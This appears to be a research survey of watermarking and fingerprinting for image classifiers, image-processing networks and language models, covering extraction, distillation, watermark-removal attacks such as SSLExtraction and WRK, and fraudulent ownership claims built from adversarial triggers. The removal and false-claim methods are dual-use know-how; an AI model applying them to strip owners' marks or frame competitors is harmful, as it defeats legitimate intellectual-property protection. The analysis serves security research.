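When the most probable class has a probability above 0.9, DynaMarks moves a random amount between 0.01 and 0.19 from it to another class. For example, the probability of "frog" might drop from 0.95 to 0.83, while that of "truck" rises by 0.12. DynaMarks picks the receiving class at random from a secret distribution, in which one class is twice as likely as each of the others. The top class always keeps at least 0.71, so the prediction stays the same. In tests on three image datasets, accuracy did not change.

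There are no triggers to check. The owner runs ordinary test images through the suspect model, the unaltered source model and the altered version. For each true class $i$ and output class $j$, this gives a distribution of probabilities from each model. The owner compares them with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions, and computes

$$\eta = \frac{\sum_{i,j} D_{\text{JS}}\big(P^{\text{original}}_{ij}\,\|\,P^{\text{suspect}}_{ij}\big)}{\sum_{i,j} D_{\text{JS}}\big(P^{\text{altered}}_{ij}\,\|\,P^{\text{suspect}}_{ij}\big)}$$

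A value above 1 means that the suspect is closer to the altered version, and the owner treats it as a copy.

| Dataset | Benign model | Surrogate with a different architecture | Surrogate trained on averaged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.19 | 2.57 | 2.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54 | 1.93 | 2.56 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 0.58 | 1.64 | 1.80 |

For the last column, the attacker sent every image 100 times and averaged the answers. Averaging cancels the random variation but not the average shift, which lowers the top class's probability by about nine percentage points.

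Chakraborty and colleagues tested only one benign model per dataset, so there is little evidence that DynaMarks avoids false accusations. The scheme makes all confident answers less confident, and $\eta$ may mostly measure that rather than the secret random draw. A benign model trained with label smoothing also gives less confident answers, so it might look like a copy. DynaMarks also fails against an attacker who keeps only the hard label (the predicted class), because this discards everything the scheme changed, whereas DAWN's false labels remain.

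### Models that return pictures

A class label leaves little room for a hidden mark, but a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains almost 200,000 values. If a model returns pictures, the owner can mark every output without visibly changing it. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (2021) applies a similar idea to services that return text.

For pictures, the approach goes back to *Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks* (2020). Zhang, Chen and colleagues extended it in *Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking* (2021) and tested it on removing rain from photographs and ribs from chest X-rays. One network, placed after the source model, hides the same logo in every output. Another, the extractor, recovers the logo from marked pictures and returns a blank image for unmarked ones.

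Their argument for why a surrogate learns the mark is simple. If the service returns $f(x)+\delta$ instead of $f(x)$, the attacker minimises

$$\lVert g(x) - (f(x)+\delta)\rVert^2$$

and the best surrogate is $g = f+\delta$, which reproduces the mark. A surrogate that copied only $f$ would have an error of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ on every picture.

This alone is a weak incentive, because an invisible mark is small. In the main X-ray test, the mark typically changed pixels by about one brightness level out of 255, while the surrogate's own errors were around 14 levels, so the mark made up less than 1% of the squared error. The mark's consistency probably matters more, since the same logo is in every output while the surrogate's errors vary. When Zhang and colleagues left out the part of the training that keeps the mark consistent, the extractor recovered only faint logos or none from surrogates.

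Tests of the full method used surrogates with four network designs and five loss functions. The extractor recovered the logo from 71–100% of each surrogate's pictures by a strict correlation test, and from 94–100% according to a classifier trained to recognise the logo. Only one surrogate scored below 93% on the correlation test. For the rain task, the attacker's photographs came from a different collection than the owner's.

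These results depend on an extra round of training, in which the extractor is trained on pictures from one surrogate built by the owner. Without this round, recovery was 0% for most surrogates. The same network hid the logo in both cases, so the surrogates' pictures probably contained traces of the logo that the extractor couldn't read without the extra training.

However, the extractor may have learned to respond partly to flaws that surrogates have in common, because its unmarked examples included no pictures from a surrogate trained on unmarked outputs. If so, an owner relying on it could accuse an innocent developer. *Generative Model Watermarking Suppressing High-Frequency Artifacts* (2023) trains its extractor to recover the watermark from one practice surrogate's pictures and only noise from another's. This should reduce the risk if the second surrogate learned from unmarked pictures.

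The mark also transfers better to good copies. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged a simple surrogate in steps, its pictures improved and the correlation test's recovery rate rose from 3% to 99%. This favours the owner, who has less reason to care about bad copies. They acknowledge that randomly cropping or resizing the pictures before training can destroy the consistency the method needs. An, Hua and colleagues (2024) found in *Box-Free Model Watermarks Are Prone to Black-Box Removal Attacks* that black-box access can be enough to remove such marks from the pictures while preserving their quality.

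### What honest customers lose, and what a leak undoes

DAWN can't distinguish thieves from honest customers, so everyone gets false answers at the same rate. Szyller and colleagues calculated a rate of 0.109% for their larger CIFAR-10 model, at which an honest customer who submitted 50,000 images would receive about 55 false answers. That hardly affects average accuracy, but a false answer can look as confident as a correct one, and asking again doesn't help. Such errors may be tolerable when sorting holiday photographs, but much less so when diagnosing cancer.

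When attackers spread their queries over many accounts, each receives only part of the trigger set, so the service has to falsify more answers to identify each account. For the model with 256 classes, Szyller and colleagues estimate that the owner could identify 35 cooperating accounts while falsifying just under 1% of the answers.

DynaMarks gives honest customers the right class with an inaccurate confidence score. For instance, a clinic that sends every case below 0.9 confidence to a specialist would refer most of the cases the source model had rated at 0.95. Marked pictures affect the customer least. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the typical change was 1 to 2.5 brightness levels.

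DAWN, DynaMarks and the separate logo network all mark the answer after the source model has computed it. A thief who has the source model's parameters can skip that step and use the unmarked model. Lukas and colleagues therefore describe active schemes such as DAWN as a defence only against attackers with black-box access. An owner who also worries that the parameters will leak needs a watermark in the model itself.

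For pictures, the owner can combine marking the answers with marking the model. Zhang and colleagues trained a rain-removal model to put the logo into its own outputs, without a separate network. It removed rain almost as well as the unmarked model, and the extractor recovered the logo from all the pictures made by the marked model's surrogates. A leaked copy would keep marking its pictures, at least until somebody modified its parameters.

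## Do these watermarks hold against an attacker who expects them?

Most of the attackers in the tests above only trained a surrogate on the source model's answers. An attacker who expects a watermark can adapt, either by learning less from the source model or by cleaning the surrogate afterwards. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) tested five adaptations against several schemes, including DAWN, entangled watermarks and MEA-Defender, and all five weakened watermarks to some degree. Smoothing the answers and keeping only the most probable class weakened them most. MEA-Defender retained more of its watermark on average than entangled watermarks did, but still failed against some adaptations. Its lowest result matters more to an owner than its average, because the attacker chooses the adaptation.

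### Learning the features elsewhere

In ordinary extraction from random parameters, the surrogate learns about images entirely from the source model's outputs. *Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack*, presented by Luan, Tan and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes an attack called SSLExtraction that learns most of this from unlabelled photographs instead. It uses self-supervised learning to train an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of features. The encoder learns to give two altered versions of the same photograph similar features and different photographs different ones. The attacker then needs the source model only for class labels.

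The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with the encoder trained on ImageNet. The attacker queried the source model with the whole CIFAR-10 training set and received hard labels. MAT is the scheme from *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features*.

| Scheme | Source accuracy | Source success rate | Accuracy after retraining | Success rate after retraining | Accuracy after SSLExtraction | Success rate after SSLExtraction |
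|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-based | 87.8% | 100% | 91.9% | 57.6% | 88.0% | 5.4% |
| MAT | 87.9% | 100% | 84.7% | 56.3% | 84.2% | 44.5% |
| Entangled | 86.1% | 26.9% | 82.2% | 36.1% | 88.7% | 5.5% |
| MEA-Defender | 86.1% | 100% | 81.3% | 45.4% | 87.5% | 2.3% |

On ImageNet, ordinary retraining left 31–41% of each watermark, while SSLExtraction left 4–6% of three watermarks and 34% of MAT's. All four SSLExtraction surrogates were accurate enough to meet the five-point limit, with a stealing loss of at most 3.3 points.

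Luan and colleagues explain that triggers are outliers among the encoder's features, because a watermark comes from changed labels and not from anything in the images themselves. The structure of the surrogate suggests a more specific reason. In its basic form, it computes

$$g(x) = \text{softmax}\big(A\,h(x) + c\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of features from the encoder. The encoder is complete before the first query, so the source model's answers determine only $A$ and $c$. Suppose that a margin-based trigger is a photograph of a frog with the label "truck". The source model learned to represent this frog much like a truck, but the attacker's encoder never saw the label and places it among other frogs. The final layer then labels it "frog" with the rest.

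This explanation is less complete for ImageNet and for the tests with few queries, where the researchers also adjusted the encoder during the last stage of training. But an ablation suggests that the independent features matter. When the researchers left out self-supervised learning, the surrogate was less accurate and kept more of the margin-based watermark. When they kept it, about 8% of the watermark remained, whichever other parts they removed. All the queries in that ablation were ImageNet photographs. Unrelated photographs had helped watermarks survive in Lukas and colleagues' Knockoff Nets tests, so their effect may depend on the surrogate learning its features from the source model.

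The method resembles the transfer learning that Lukas and colleagues had found very effective, but its encoder needs no labels. The new test also includes three watermarks that postdate the earlier comparison.

### What 10,000 queries can do

With 10,000 queries to the margin-based CIFAR-10 model, the SSLExtraction surrogate was 85% accurate, compared with 87% for the source model. Its watermark success rate was below 10%. Surrogates from three rival methods were over 15 points less accurate and kept about 30% of the watermark.

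Results with fewer queries varied more. At 5,000 queries, the surrogate's accuracy ranged from 70% to 84%, depending on the self-supervised method and the photographs used to train the encoder. With an encoder trained on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, 500 queries were enough to reach 83% accuracy, with 2.9% of the watermark remaining. Luan and colleagues conclude that owners should above all keep their training data private.

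Researchers disagree about whether extraction is a realistic threat. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEW*, designed a watermark for models that anyone can download, and did not test it against extraction. They argue that extraction takes too much suitable data and computing, and that someone with those resources would more likely build their own model than risk a legal dispute. SSLExtraction weakens the claim about resources, since training the encoder on a single A100 graphics processor took 3 hours with CIFAR-10 images or 18 hours with ImageNet images.

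But a good encoder also makes it cheaper to train a model without extracting someone else's. At five cents a label, the price in the earlier example budget, 500 human labels would cost $25, so querying the source model saves little money unless the labels need a specialist.

### Removing the watermark after extraction

An attacker who has trained a surrogate has its parameters and can modify it like any other model. Xiao and colleagues tested this second stage with their own attack, WRK. It targets the class boundary between original and marked images, which they consider the weak point of entangled watermarks and MEA-Defender. WRK retrains the surrogate to disturb the regions where such boundaries are likely to lie, and does not need the triggers. On CIFAR-10, it used 2,500 labelled images, or 5% of the training set.

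The next table gives the success rates of CIFAR-10 surrogates before and after removal. FST is an older method for removing backdoors. The class-feature results are the combined rates, which count matches with either the owner's label or a second, predicted label.

| Watermark | After extraction | After extraction and WRK | After extraction and FST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 99.7% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
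| MEA-Defender | 99.2% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| Class-feature | 94.0% | 79.3% | 78.7% |

WRK lowered the surrogates' accuracy by less than one point. FST lowered it by up to 2.4 points, but removed the entangled and MEA-Defender watermarks just as thoroughly as WRK did. This contradicts the paper's summary of its results, which states that eight earlier removal methods fail against entangled watermarks. The paper acknowledges elsewhere that FST works on them.

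Two of the paper's headline figures also need qualification. Xiao and colleagues write that WRK reduces the success rates of existing schemes by at least 88.79%. That number matches a drop in percentage points, from 94.79% to 6.00%, on a source model with an ordinary backdoor. The surrogates of the two entangled schemes lost slightly more, about 94 points each. Xiao and colleagues also write that class-feature watermarks kept success rates of at least 70.15% after extraction and WRK, but their results table lists 64.67% for CIFAR-100 images in 20 broad classes.

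The watermark would still be easy to detect at that level, because benign models had a combined rate of 6.7% on the same task. Even without the second label, surrogates across the five tasks gave the owner's label on 56–73% of the watermark images after WRK.

The scheme's compactness term had made little difference to whether the watermark survived extraction, but it helped against WRK. In one test on a source model, WRK cut the ordinary success rate from 100% to 19.6%, but the representations of the watermark images stayed close together, and most of the images moved as a group to another class. The combined rate also counts matches to this second label. It is fair only if the owner fixes that label in advance, because an owner who chose the most common label after seeing the results would get more chance matches from benign models. Xiao and colleagues predict the label from the directions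 in which the classes vary, but they acknowledge that the images may also scatter over several classes.

The same team designed WRK and the watermark that withstood it, and WRK targets a weakness that class-feature watermarks avoid by design. The team also tested nine other removal methods on CIFAR-10 surrogates, and the combined rate stayed above 72%. There seem to be no independent tests of the scheme, and Luan and colleagues did not include it in theirs. SSLExtraction might well defeat it, because the watermark works only if the invented class's varied images share a label, and an encoder that never learned that class would probably not group them together.

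### What a match proves

Luan and colleagues tested five benign models with different architectures, and these matched 45.4% of the MAT triggers on average. The success rate of 44.5% for MAT therefore gives the owner no evidence that a suspect model was copied, and it does not mean the removal failed.

Ambiguous images can cause an honest developer's model to match the owner's watermark. Luan and colleagues give the example of a picture that a model considers 51% likely to be a car and 49% likely to be a truck. The owner can easily embed a watermark by training the model to answer "truck", but an honest developer's model may also answer "truck". MAT builds its watermark on features that occur in ordinary images, which helps surrogate models learn it but apparently also leads honest developers' models to give the owner's label.

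Luan and colleagues count a watermark as removed when its success rate is 30% or less, a limit they take from MEA-Defender. Using the same limit for all schemes gives wrong results here. The average benign model would count as a copy under MAT, and the source model with the entangled watermark would count as clean because its success rate is 26.9%.

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to set a limit for each scheme. A judge can use the highest match rate among benign models, the lowest among known surrogates, or an average over both groups. They consider the average the most sensible in practice. Whether SSLExtraction succeeded depends on which limit is used, as a calculation from its CIFAR-10 results shows. The benign threshold below is the average for the benign models plus 1.645 standard deviations, as in Lukas and colleagues'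 method. The midpoint is halfway between the benign average and the retrained surrogate's match rate.

| Scheme | Benign average | Benign threshold | Midpoint | SSLExtraction surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-based | 0.6% | 3.1% | 29.1% | 5.4% |
| MAT | 45.4% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 44.5% |
| Entangled | 0.5% | 3.2% | 18.3% | 5.5% |
| MEA-Defender | 1.4% | 3.3% | 23.4% | 2.3% |

At the midpoint threshold, none of the four surrogates counts as a copy, but at the benign threshold the margin-based and entangled surrogates still do. If a benign model has a 0.64% chance of matching each margin-based trigger independently, it would match five or more out of 100 only about once in 2,000 cases. The thresholds are rough because the printed standard deviations for these two schemes are larger than is possible for five success rates with such low averages. A smaller spread would lower the thresholds,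 so both surrogates would still exceed them.

### A ratio of p-values

Luan and colleagues propose to drop thresholds on the success rate and ask whether the suspect behaves more like the source model or like a benign one. They collect the labels that all three models give to the triggers. A chi-squared test then measures whether two models' labels are associated. Its p-value is the probability of an association at least that strong if the labels were independent. With $p_w$ for the suspect and the watermarked source model, and $p_b$ for the suspect and the benign model, the measure is

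$$r = \frac{p_w}{p_b}$$

A small ratio $r$ suggests copying. For the margin-based scheme, the retrained surrogate had $r = 10^{-30}/10^{-8} = 10^{-22}$, while the SSLExtraction surrogate had $r = 10^{-1}/10^{-86} = 10^{85}$. The benign comparison improves on a success rate alone because it exposes triggers that every model would match.

A model can resemble a benign model more than the source model and still be a copy. Under MAT, the retrained surrogate matched 56.3% of the triggers, about 11 points more than the benign models. Its ratio was $10^{40}$, which would clear it even though it had learned directly from the source model. Another extraction attack left 18.9% of the entangled watermark, compared with 0.5% in benign models, and the ratio was $10^{52}$. An accurate surrogate gives many triggers their ordinary labels, so it resembles a benign model even when it also gives the owner's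 label far more often than chance would explain.

The size of the ratio is also hard to interpret. If the owner doubles the number of triggers and the pattern of answers stays the same, both p-values are roughly squared, and so is the ratio. A value of $10^{-22}$ becomes about $10^{-44}$, even though the models are the same. The method doesn't give a rate of false accusations, and it requires a benign model, which the owner may have to train for the purpose. Some of the published values are wrong. For one MAT surrogate, $10^{-54}$ divided by $10^{-102}$ appears as $10^{-48}$ instead of $10^{48}$, which changes the verdict from benign to stolen.

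Karim and colleagues avoid these problems by making the secret message random. A model trained without the owner's key should match each bit with probability one half, so the p-value follows from the binomial distribution. Such a model would match 46 or more of 64 bits by chance about three times in 10,000. However, the owner needs the suspect model's raw scores or internal features to read the watermark, and the researchers exclude attackers who receive only hard labels.

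### False accusations

An owner can also cheat. The commitments that Adi and colleagues require prevent the simplest fraud, but Liu and colleagues show that an accuser can make a false claim even against a model that doesn't exist yet.

A dishonest accuser trains a model on data like a competitor's and makes adversarial examples for it, which often mislead other models too. The accuser commits to these examples as watermark triggers, waits for the competitor to release a model, and then claims that it is a copy. The timestamps don't reveal the fraud, because the accuser did commit to the triggers before the competitor's model was released.

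Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership schemes that do not hide a mark in the model's parameters. In all 16, a judge checks a suspect model's answers to a list of inputs. They tested false ownership claims against Adi's watermark, entangled watermarks, DAWN and two fingerprinting methods, which identify a model by traits it already has. In realistic settings, the claims succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service.

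Adi's scheme gives a dishonest accuser the most freedom, since any wrong label works. Entangled watermarks require the same label for every trigger, and adversarial examples aimed at a particular label transfer less reliably. DAWN calculates each label from a secret key, but the accuser can search for image alterations that make models give that label. In over 88% of cases, the altered image kept the internal summary from which DAWN derives the label, so it passed the key check. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar false claims against three other fingerprinting methods. After the attack, unrelated models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer.

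A low threshold makes this fraud easier, which is a reason not to treat five matches in 100 as proof against the margin-based surrogate above. A judge could also run the submitted triggers through several benign models, because triggers that mislead all of them would stand out. The judge would have to train those models independently of the accuser, and a thorough accuser might still find triggers that mislead the suspect's type of network more than others.

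### Why the same watermark passes one test and fails another

The two stress tests gave different results for how much of each watermark survives ordinary extraction, even though both used CIFAR-10. The figures for Luan and colleagues are for plain retraining, and those for Xiao and colleagues are for the more accurate of their two extraction methods.

| | Luan and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
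|---|---|---|
| Queries | whole training set (50,000) | 25,000, at most 2,500 from the task |
| Form of the answers | hard labels | not stated |
| Margin-based | 57.6% | 10.0% |
| Entangled | 36.1% | 99.7% |
| MEA-Defender | 45.4% | 99.2% |

The margin-based watermark survives best in one test and worst in the other, probably in large part because the attackers used different images. Kim and colleagues, who designed the scheme, also queried the source model with its own training images and measured 51% with hard labels, close to the 57.6% here. Xiao and colleagues and *DeepTracer* used mostly different images and measured 10% and 22%, respectively.

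The attacker's queries may have included the triggers. Margin-based triggers are ordinary CIFAR-10 images with wrong labels, and Luan and colleagues describe the trigger set as part of the training data. They also write that fewer queries reduce the chance of picking a trigger. If the attacker sent triggers, the source model returned the owner's labels, and the surrogate only had to memorise those labels. A real attacker with other photographs would be unlikely to send the triggers.

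The training settings also matter. Xiao and colleagues' margin-based source model was unusually inaccurate, and their 10% figure means that one of ten triggers matched, the same rate as for benign models.

For entangled watermarks, the main difference between the two tests is again how well the source model learned the triggers, since it matched 99.9% of them in one and 26.9% in the other. That can't be the only reason, because on ImageNet Luan and colleagues' source model matched 96.5% of the triggers, but the retrained surrogate matched only 38.1%. On CIFAR-10, their retrained surrogate matched more triggers than its source model, which they don't explain.

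The type of label may explain the gap for MEA-Defender. MEA-Defender reports that 84–98% of the watermark survives extraction with soft labels, but acknowledges that it doesn't survive with hard labels. The 45.4% with hard labels is lower than the soft-label figures, as expected, but higher than that acknowledgment suggests. Survival also varied widely with the extraction method. With the same source model and hard labels, the five existing attacks in that study left between 27.5% and 67.7% of the watermark.

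### Rehearsing the attack

One response is to train the source model against a simulated thief. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, let the owner extract a practice surrogate and use its mistakes on the triggers to correct the source model. If $\theta$ stands for the source model's parameters and $\varphi$ for the practice surrogate's, one step of extraction gives

$$\varphi' = \varphi - \lambda\,\nabla_{\varphi}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_\theta \,\|\, g_\varphi\big)$$

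The source model's answers determine the direction of this step, so $\varphi'$ depends on $\theta$. The owner can therefore calculate how a small change in $\theta$ would affect the surrogate's error on the triggers after the step, and adjust $\theta$ to reduce that error. A second term in the training loss preserves accuracy on the task. Giving that term more weight usually makes the watermark less durable.

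An earlier scheme, SSW, used a practice surrogate to improve the triggers. This can produce triggers that benign models also match, so SSW had to include benign models in the training. Mei and colleagues keep the triggers fixed and report few false positives without this step. They also report that the watermark became much more durable after one pass through the training data and that it withstood later attempts to remove it from the surrogate.

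The practice surrogate has the same architecture as the source model and learns from the same training images. Mei and colleagues regard this as the worst case for the owner, because a real attacker would know less. But this setup may favour the watermark, since margin-based watermarks survived mainly when the attacker used the owner's images. SSLExtraction differs more fundamentally from this setup, because its surrogate learns most of its features from photographs that the source model never labelled.

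## Does distilling a language model remove its watermark?

Distilling a language model usually removes a planted fingerprint, which is a secret prompt that triggers a secret response. However, a text watermark, which is a slight statistical bias in everything the model writes, often survives because the surrogate learns the bias from the text it is trained on. The owner may need a great deal of the surrogate's text to detect it.

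Distillation here broadly means training on another model's outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one token from that distribution. Someone copying the model normally sees only the sampled tokens, which are equivalent to hard labels, and trains the surrogate to predict each token from the ones before it.

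### Secret prompts and responses

Planted fingerprints work like trigger sets. In Chain & Hash, the owner trains the model to answer ten private prompts with responses from a list of 256, and two correct responses identify a copy. Instructional Fingerprinting uses eight private prompts and requires only one match. Scalable Fingerprinting uses 1,024 prompts with unlikely responses, and CTCC uses the relation between successive turns of a conversation as its trigger.

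Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, tested all four fingerprints under distillation. They queried fingerprinted versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, and trained new models on 1,000 of the answers. Grade-school maths problems made up between 0% and 80% of the queries, and the rest were general instructions. All four fingerprints disappeared in every run, because none of the queries contained a secret prompt.

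The same fingerprints often survived when the researchers continued to train the marked model itself. CTCC survived on all four datasets they tried, Instructional Fingerprinting on three, and Chain & Hash on two.

A fifth scheme trains the model to put a text watermark into its answers to maths questions, rather than using secret prompts. It also failed in every surrogate, even when 800 of the 1,000 queries were maths problems. The small number of answers is a likely reason, since studies that found surrogates inheriting text watermarks used either far more answers or much longer ones.

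### Fingerprints meant to survive

Sun and colleagues' own scheme, PROSE, ties the watermark to a subject. The owner picks the subject, such as maths, and a private set of sentence structures for the conclusion of an answer. A maths structure might relate a calculation to its result, and a medical one might relate symptoms to a diagnosis. The structures are defined by meaning, so many wordings can match the same one. The owner then trains the model on answers that end with these structures, mixed with an equal number of ordinary answers.

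To check a suspect model, the owner asks 100 new maths questions and counts the matching conclusions. From tests on unmarked models, Sun and colleagues put the rate of chance matches at no more than 2.95%. They set the threshold with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent outcomes is likely to stray from its average. For $M$ questions, a chance rate $p_0$ and a false alarm rate $\alpha$, it is

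$$\tau = \left\lceil M p_0 + \sqrt{\tfrac{M}{2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\alpha}} \right\rceil = \lceil 2.95 + 18.58 \rceil = 22$$

with $M=100$ and $\alpha=0.1\%$. The owner needs more than 22 matches. An exact binomial calculation would require only ten, so the threshold is cautious.

The marked model matched on 98 of 100 questions. A surrogate matched on 57 when only 5% of the copier's queries, or 50 problems, were about maths, and on about 90 when the share was higher. With no maths queries, the surrogate passed as clean, but it had not copied the model's maths answers either. PROSE survives distillation because the mark appears in answers to ordinary questions. The test covered one source model and one subject, and the copier knew nothing about the private structures.

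Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, use a fingerprint in the older sense, a trait that the unmodified model already has. They start from a multiple-choice question and search for a string of text that, placed in front of it, makes the source model switch to an answer it would otherwise almost never give. If the chosen answer has probability $q_0$ without the string and $q_1$ with it, the strength of the fingerprint is

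$$\Gamma = \min\left\{\ln\frac{q_1}{1-q_1},\ -\ln\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\right\}$$

If the string raises the probability of answer D from 2% to 90%, the two values are 2.20 and 3.89, and the strength is 2.20. A stronger fingerprint should survive more changes to the model. But the strongest strings also started to work on unrelated models, so the search stops once $\Gamma$ reaches a set value.

For the distillation test, Wu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B ordinary multiple-choice questions and trained a Llama-2-7B model on 2,472 of its answers. Training raised the Llama model's accuracy from 53% to 69%, compared with 79% for Mistral. They then compared the Llama model's fingerprint score with those of independent models using AUC, the probability that a copy scores higher than an independent model, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

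| Method | AUC before distillation | AUC after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| TRAP | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ProFLingo | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| ZeroPrint | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The other three methods also use traits of the unmodified model, but none of them identified the surrogate. The increase from 0.31 to 0.88 suggests that the surrogate learned some of the source model's peculiarities from ordinary answers.

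An AUC of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it looks when there is only one surrogate. Wu and colleagues list eight independent models for Mistral, and every value in the table is a multiple of one sixteenth, which is consistent with comparing the surrogate to those eight. If so, the surrogate scored either higher than seven of them and lower than one, or higher than six and level with two. Any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag at least one independent model. The copier's questions had the same format as the fingerprints, which probably helped the surrogate pick them up. A surrogate trained on answers to requests for essays or code might pick up less.

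### A bias in every answer

A text watermark doesn't depend on the copier's choice of prompts, because the source model puts it into all its answers, much as some owners mark the answers of a classifier. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each token. The division depends on the last few tokens, so it changes constantly and looks random. The model then favours the green tokens. As Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, describe it, the scheme adds a constant $\delta$ to the raw score $l_i$ of each green token:

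$$l_i' = \begin{cases} l_i + \delta & \text{if token } i \text{ is green}\\ l_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "cold" or "chilly", and only "cold" is green. With $\delta=2$, the odds of "cold" rise from 1 to $e^2 \approx 7.4$, a probability of 88%. The effect is much smaller when one token is nearly certain. If a red token has a probability of 99.9% and the only alternative is green, the same bias lowers the red token's probability to 99.3%.

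Anyone who knows the rule can count the green tokens in a text without running the model. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, a text of $T$ tokens by an unmarked author should contain about $\gamma T$ of them. The z-score states how many standard deviations the actual number $G$ lies above that:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)\,T}}$$

With half the vocabulary green, 130 green tokens out of 200 give $z = 30/\sqrt{50} \approx 4.2$, a score that would be reached by chance about once in 90,000 texts. Detecting a weaker bias takes more text. If only 52% of the tokens are green, $z$ is 0.6 for 200 tokens, 4 for 10,000 tokens and 40 for a million. Surrogates tend to inherit a weakened bias, but they can generate any amount of text for the owner to test.

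SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind built into its Gemini chatbots, replaces the green list with a knockout tournament. At each step the model draws $2^m$ candidate tokens, possibly with repeats, from its own probabilities. The secret rule gives each token a value of 0 or 1 for each of the $m$ rounds. In each round the candidates are compared in pairs and the one with the higher value advances, until the last one left becomes the next token. The detector averages these values over the text, and unmarked text averages about one half. In a single round between two different tokens, the winner has the value 1 three times out of four. If both candidates are the same token, the round can't affect the choice, so the average stays at one half.

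The tournament doesn't favour any token on average over all possible keys. But the owner uses one key for a long time, and with that key the tournament always favours the same candidates after the same preceding tokens, which a surrogate can learn like any other pattern.

Over many examples, training moves the surrogate's token probabilities towards how often each token appears in the source model's text. If the watermark makes the source model write "cold" after certain tokens 88% of the time instead of 50%, the surrogate's probability of writing "cold" there also moves towards 88%. Sander and colleagues and Gu and colleagues showed in 2024 that surrogates inherit watermarks in this way, an effect known as radioactivity. Pan and colleagues report that earlier tests reached p-values below $10^{-30}$, even with prompts that were not in the surrogate's training data.

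### How much the surrogate inherits

Whether a distilled model inherits a watermark depends heavily on how many preceding tokens the watermark's secret rule uses. Pan and colleagues had GLM-4-9b-chat write 200,000 question-answer pairs with each watermark and trained the smaller Llama-7b on them. They then gave the trained model prompts from web pages and tested its text for the watermark in groups of a million tokens. Their window size also counts the new token, so a window of 4 means three preceding tokens.

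| Window size | Preceding tokens | Median p-value, green list | Implied share of green tokens | Median p-value, SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $6\times10^{-25979}$ | 67.3% | $6\times10^{-4028}$ |
| 2 | 1 | $5\times10^{-2537}$ | 55.4% | $6\times10^{-887}$ |
| 3 | 2 | $2\times10^{-23}$ | 50.5% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.14 | 50.05% | 0.64 |

The implied shares are calculated from the p-values, assuming that half the vocabulary is green. They show how small the inherited bias becomes. At a window size of 1, a thousand tokens of the surrogate's text gave a p-value of about $10^{-28}$. At size 2, a similar p-value required 10,000 tokens, and at size 3 even a million tokens gave a slightly higher one.

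With a window of 1, the same tokens are always green, so the surrogate learns the same rule from every token in the training data. With a window of 2, each preceding token has its own green list. With a window of 4 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3\times10^{13}$ possible sequences of three preceding tokens, and the surrogate sees hardly any of them often enough to learn their green lists. Pan and colleagues confirmed that the surrogate inherited the most bias from frequent sequences. It inherited almost none from sequences that made up less than about one in 20,000 of those in the training data.

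SynthID-Text faded sooner than the green list, probably because it left a weaker bias to begin with. At a window size of 1, a thousand tokens of the surrogate's text gave a p-value of about $10^{-5}$ for SynthID-Text, compared with $10^{-28}$ for the green list.

An owner can't simply choose the shortest window, because a short one may make the text repetitive. In some schemes, the same preceding tokens always lead to the same choice. Pan and colleagues also found that a copier can deliberately remove the inherited watermark without losing the abilities the surrogate has gained.

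### What the owner can examine

A watermark that is undetectable in the surrogate's text may still be detectable in its predictions. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, present a watermark from the company Meta that uses three preceding tokens, the setting at which Pan and colleagues found nothing. It builds on a method called Gumbel-max. The secret rule assigns each token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, and the model, which gives that token the probability $p_v$, writes the token with the highest value of

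$$R_v^{\,1/p_v}$$

Suppose "cold" has a probability of 0.6 and "chilly" 0.4, and their random numbers are 0.5 and 0.7. The values are then $0.5^{1/0.6} \approx 0.31$ and $0.7^{1/0.4} \approx 0.41$, so the model writes "chilly", which has the higher value. Over many random numbers, it would still write "cold" 60% of the time. Gumbel-max always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so TextSeal switches at random between two keys to restore some variety.

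Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter source model solve maths problems and trained a 3-billion-parameter surrogate on about 2,000 to 2,400 of its solutions. Training on solutions watermarked with TextSeal raised the surrogate's accuracy on grade-school maths from 64.5% to 79.9%, while training on unmarked solutions raised it to 75.5%. To test for the watermark, they fed the surrogate its own training texts and recorded the token it gave the highest probability at each point. The test gave a p-value of $4\times10^{-110}$ for TextSeal. The SynthID-Text and original Gumbel-max watermarks, used with the same window, also passed to their surrogates.

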